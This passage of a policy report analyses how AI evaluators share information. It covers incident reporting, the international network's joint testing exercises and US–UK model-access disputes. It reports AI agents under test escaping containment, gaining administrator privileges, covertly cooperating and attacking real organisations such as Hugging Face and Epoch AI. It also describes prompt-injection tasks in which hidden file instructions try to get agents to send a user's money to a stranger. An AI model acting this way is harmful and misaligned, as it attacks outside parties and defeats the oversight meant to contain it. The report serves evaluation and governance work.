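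Irregular could have told every client that its test environment was connected to the internet and that they should check their logs. This would have been the most useful warning, and it would have revealed no developer's secrets because it didn't need to name any model or describe what a model did. Each testing contract could require evaluators to send such a warning within a few days of discovering a fault in equipment that several clients share. This wouldn't require a new organisation, though a body that assigned evaluators could insist on the clause.

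Such a warning might have prevented some of the break-ins if the tests ran one after another and someone noticed the first in time. If the tests ran simultaneously, or nobody was watching the network traffic, there would have been no warning to send. The date Irregular discovered the problem is not public. If it found out only in late July, it told its clients promptly, and the two-month delay was a failure to monitor the tests rather than a failure to share information.

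A warning in June might also have helped OpenAI before its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That attack had a different cause, because the agents found their own way to the internet from an environment meant to contain them. But news that other models had attacked real companies during a test would have given OpenAI a reason to check every barrier. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, OpenAI had its own warning on 4 July, when its agents caused a service outage after gaining administrator privileges. The company removed the privileges, repaired the system and continued training, and the attack followed within days.

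On its own, the outage could be mistaken for a local fault in access controls. Together with a contractor's reports that several companies' models had broken into real systems, it would have looked more like a general danger. Pooling information can help in this situation, but nobody can know whether a second warning would have led OpenAI's staff to pause the training. The first warning came from OpenAI's own systems and did not stop it.

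The law did little to fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The publicity may have prompted companies to search their records, which would be a benefit of disclosure even without a formal channel. Irregular alerted its clients in the same month, though the timing could be a coincidence.

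By October, the earlier break-ins were common knowledge among people who test AI agents, but agents still targeted a real organisation's website. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month, during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute, and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

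## Joint testing and sharing between countries

Governments that test AI models answer to no common authority, so each decides how far to cooperate. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testers from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later. The United Kingdom is coordinating it in 2026.

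The network has none of the powers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted for their consortium, such as certifying evaluators or assigning them to models. It cannot order a member to run a test or share a result. Its members publish advice on evaluation and have run three joint testing exercises, which are the closest thing to an experiment on coordination among AI evaluators.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tests |
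|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Three ran tests, and others gave advice | Llama 3.1 405B | Arithmetic, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| Second, early 2025 | All ten took part | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking |
| Third, July 2025 | Nine, without the United States | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks |

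### Why the same test gave different scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama the same set of school arithmetic problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports accuracy of 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 per cent in the British one and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean one.

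To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. Once they had corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, which cut the model's measured error rate by more than half. The first score was plausible, so Singapore might never have noticed the fault without the other two results.

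The reading test produced a larger gap, which was not caused by faulty code. The test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American testers spent extra time refining their instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the others gave it basic instructions. A casual user might get results like the British ones, and a more determined user might get results like the American ones.

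The institutes dealt with this by reporting the range of results. That is better than averaging them, at least in tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also work hard on the instructions. A body that pooled the three scores without knowing how each institute obtained them would underestimate what the model could do.

For the hacking tests in the second exercise, members agreed on the instructions in advance and used the same testing tool, the British institute's Inspect. This saved them time reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

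### Grading answers in ten languages

The rest of the second exercise examined whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, copyright and ways round a model's safeguards (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests on two models in all ten languages, a third AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. On average, the human graders accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

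The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, a language of southern India. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped with the harmful request anyway, which the grader accepted because of the warning. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, humans found 111 unacceptable, and the grader missed 59 of them. It never rejected an answer that a human had accepted, and the Japanese team thought it showed promise for screening, but a screening tool needs above all to avoid missing harmful answers.

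Human graders disagreed with each other too. A French speaker and an English speaker read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French speaker thought they gave usable instructions. One prompt was meant to test whether models respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian graders pointed out that it had expired in Canada in 2016, so even a perfect translation would test something different there. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, which leaves less than a fifth that could come from the graders.

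Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in their own computing environments. These repeats could have provided another measure of how far institutes' results differ, but the exercise's main findings do not include the size of any difference.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Human graders passed an average of 46 per cent of one model's attempts and 23 per cent of the other's.

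After the second exercise, the institutes switched from one AI grader to two and kept the AI grades on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human graders. The AI graders still disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of attempts, depending on the grader and the language. This does not show that the changes failed, because the tasks were harder to judge and the models were different.

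Local knowledge helped explain some of the scores. In tests of data leaks, one model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the transcripts and found that the agents often failed to operate their tools in Farsi, so they were probably unable to follow the hidden instructions. Someone who received only the scores could easily have concluded that the model's safeguards were stronger in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

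Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, changing one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes.

Faults in the test itself mattered more. A keyword search suggested that problems such as missing files or failed internet connections had affected 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The institutes found this fault by reading transcripts. Because all three used the same tasks, they could have agreed perfectly and still made the correlated error of underestimating the models.

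The joint report also contradicts itself. Its analysis finds that one model got worse as the testers made its answers more random, while the other was unaffected, but its closing advice swaps the two. Contributors from nine institutes did not catch the error, though it does little harm because the models are anonymous.

### Who runs the tests

In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the speakers best able to notice the graders' mistakes had little control over the graders. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member.

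Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the exercise. This would cost more, and Canada may have been content with its role. But the pilot found Singapore's error because three institutes each ran the test. If one institute runs all the tests, the others can check its grades but may not notice a mistake in how it ran the model. A cheaper compromise would be for a second institute to repeat a sample of each test.

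### What the exercises measure

The exercises mainly measure whether evaluators use consistent methods. The pilot gives the clearest evidence that sharing code and transcripts can correct an error and help evaluators understand each other's results, because it includes scores from before and after the institutes compared their work.

The joint exercises do not show that sharing leads to better decisions. Anyone could already download the models in the first two exercises, so no release depended on the results. The network warned against using the second exercise to judge whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. The published results of the second and third exercises also do not identify which model did worse, so a company choosing between the models would learn little from them.

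The pilot's method would be hardest to use for tests where mistakes are most serious. In the pilot, the institutes could share everything because the tests of arithmetic and reading were public. If American and Kenyan testers got different results on a classified hacking test, they might not be allowed to compare the questions or answers.

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the whole network after the third, but two members have continued on a smaller scale. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise.

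### Agreed principles and what to publish

In February 2026, the network set out what its members agreed on in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, a distinction that would have explained the gap in the pilot's reading scores. They should also read transcripts to catch faults, report how uncertain their results are, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members hadn't agreed on how flexible a standard report form should be, or on how much to share about dangerous capabilities.

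The network completed more detailed guidance in July, mainly for evaluators outside government. The AI Security Institute says the guidance covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, get the best performance from a model, keep logs, and find faults. Much of this addresses problems that the joint exercises exposed. Evaluators do not have to follow the guidance, and it is unclear how many do.

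In an accompanying essay, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness unless there is a reason for secrecy. It says evaluators should publish the purpose and method of a test, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should withhold hazardous material and a large share of the test questions, but can explain how they wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Readers can then judge how careful the evaluators were, although they cannot repeat the test.

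The Canadian department counts the network's members among the trusted bodies that could receive methods of defeating safeguards. In the earlier example, an evaluator that found a fault in company A's model could tell the British institute, which could then test company B's model for the same fault. The network would then serve partly as a clearing house. But the evaluator's contract with A could still prevent it from telling the institute, and no member would have a duty to warn B.

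The French institute's contribution deals most directly with decisions. The institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking who will use a result, for what decision, and which results would change that decision. If evaluators recorded their answers before each test, researchers could later check whether the decision changed, which would provide evidence that the joint exercises lack.

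### When Washington closed a channel

News emerged in late September 2026 that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them abroad.

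The effect on particular models is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the request to Anthropic's decision to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg had reported only that Anthropic did not share its latest Mythos model and gave the institute no explanation.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, so developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology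 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Reviewing a model in its home country first may reduce the risk of leaks, since every additional organisation with early access is another possible source. But the delay could make the British test useless. If US officials took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer released the model soon afterwards, British testers would have little time to find a fault and persuade the company to fix it. The British testers' separate judgement is also more valuable now that CAISI's staff have been asked to report informally to the White House.

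Britain was coordinating the network and the United States was a member, but this did not protect Britain's access. Even with better testing methods, the British institute would still need permission from the developer and, in practice, the tolerance of the US government.

### The Paris call and the US-China channel

In November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the abilities and risks of their most advanced models and to develop common technical standards.

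The promise of early warnings goes further than the network's advice because it concerns what companies do when they find a danger, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. The US and Chinese governments have not signed, and neither have Google or Meta. If OpenAI discovered a fault that Google's models probably shared, the call would commit OpenAI to giving a warning, but Google has made no matching promise.

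The United States and China have a separate arrangement. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US government also announced a channel for AI incidents. It is unclear whether either country has used the channel. If an agent running on a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network, an agreed contact could save officials days of working out whom to call. But the two countries would not necessarily use an incident channel to report a fault that testers had found before anyone exploited it.
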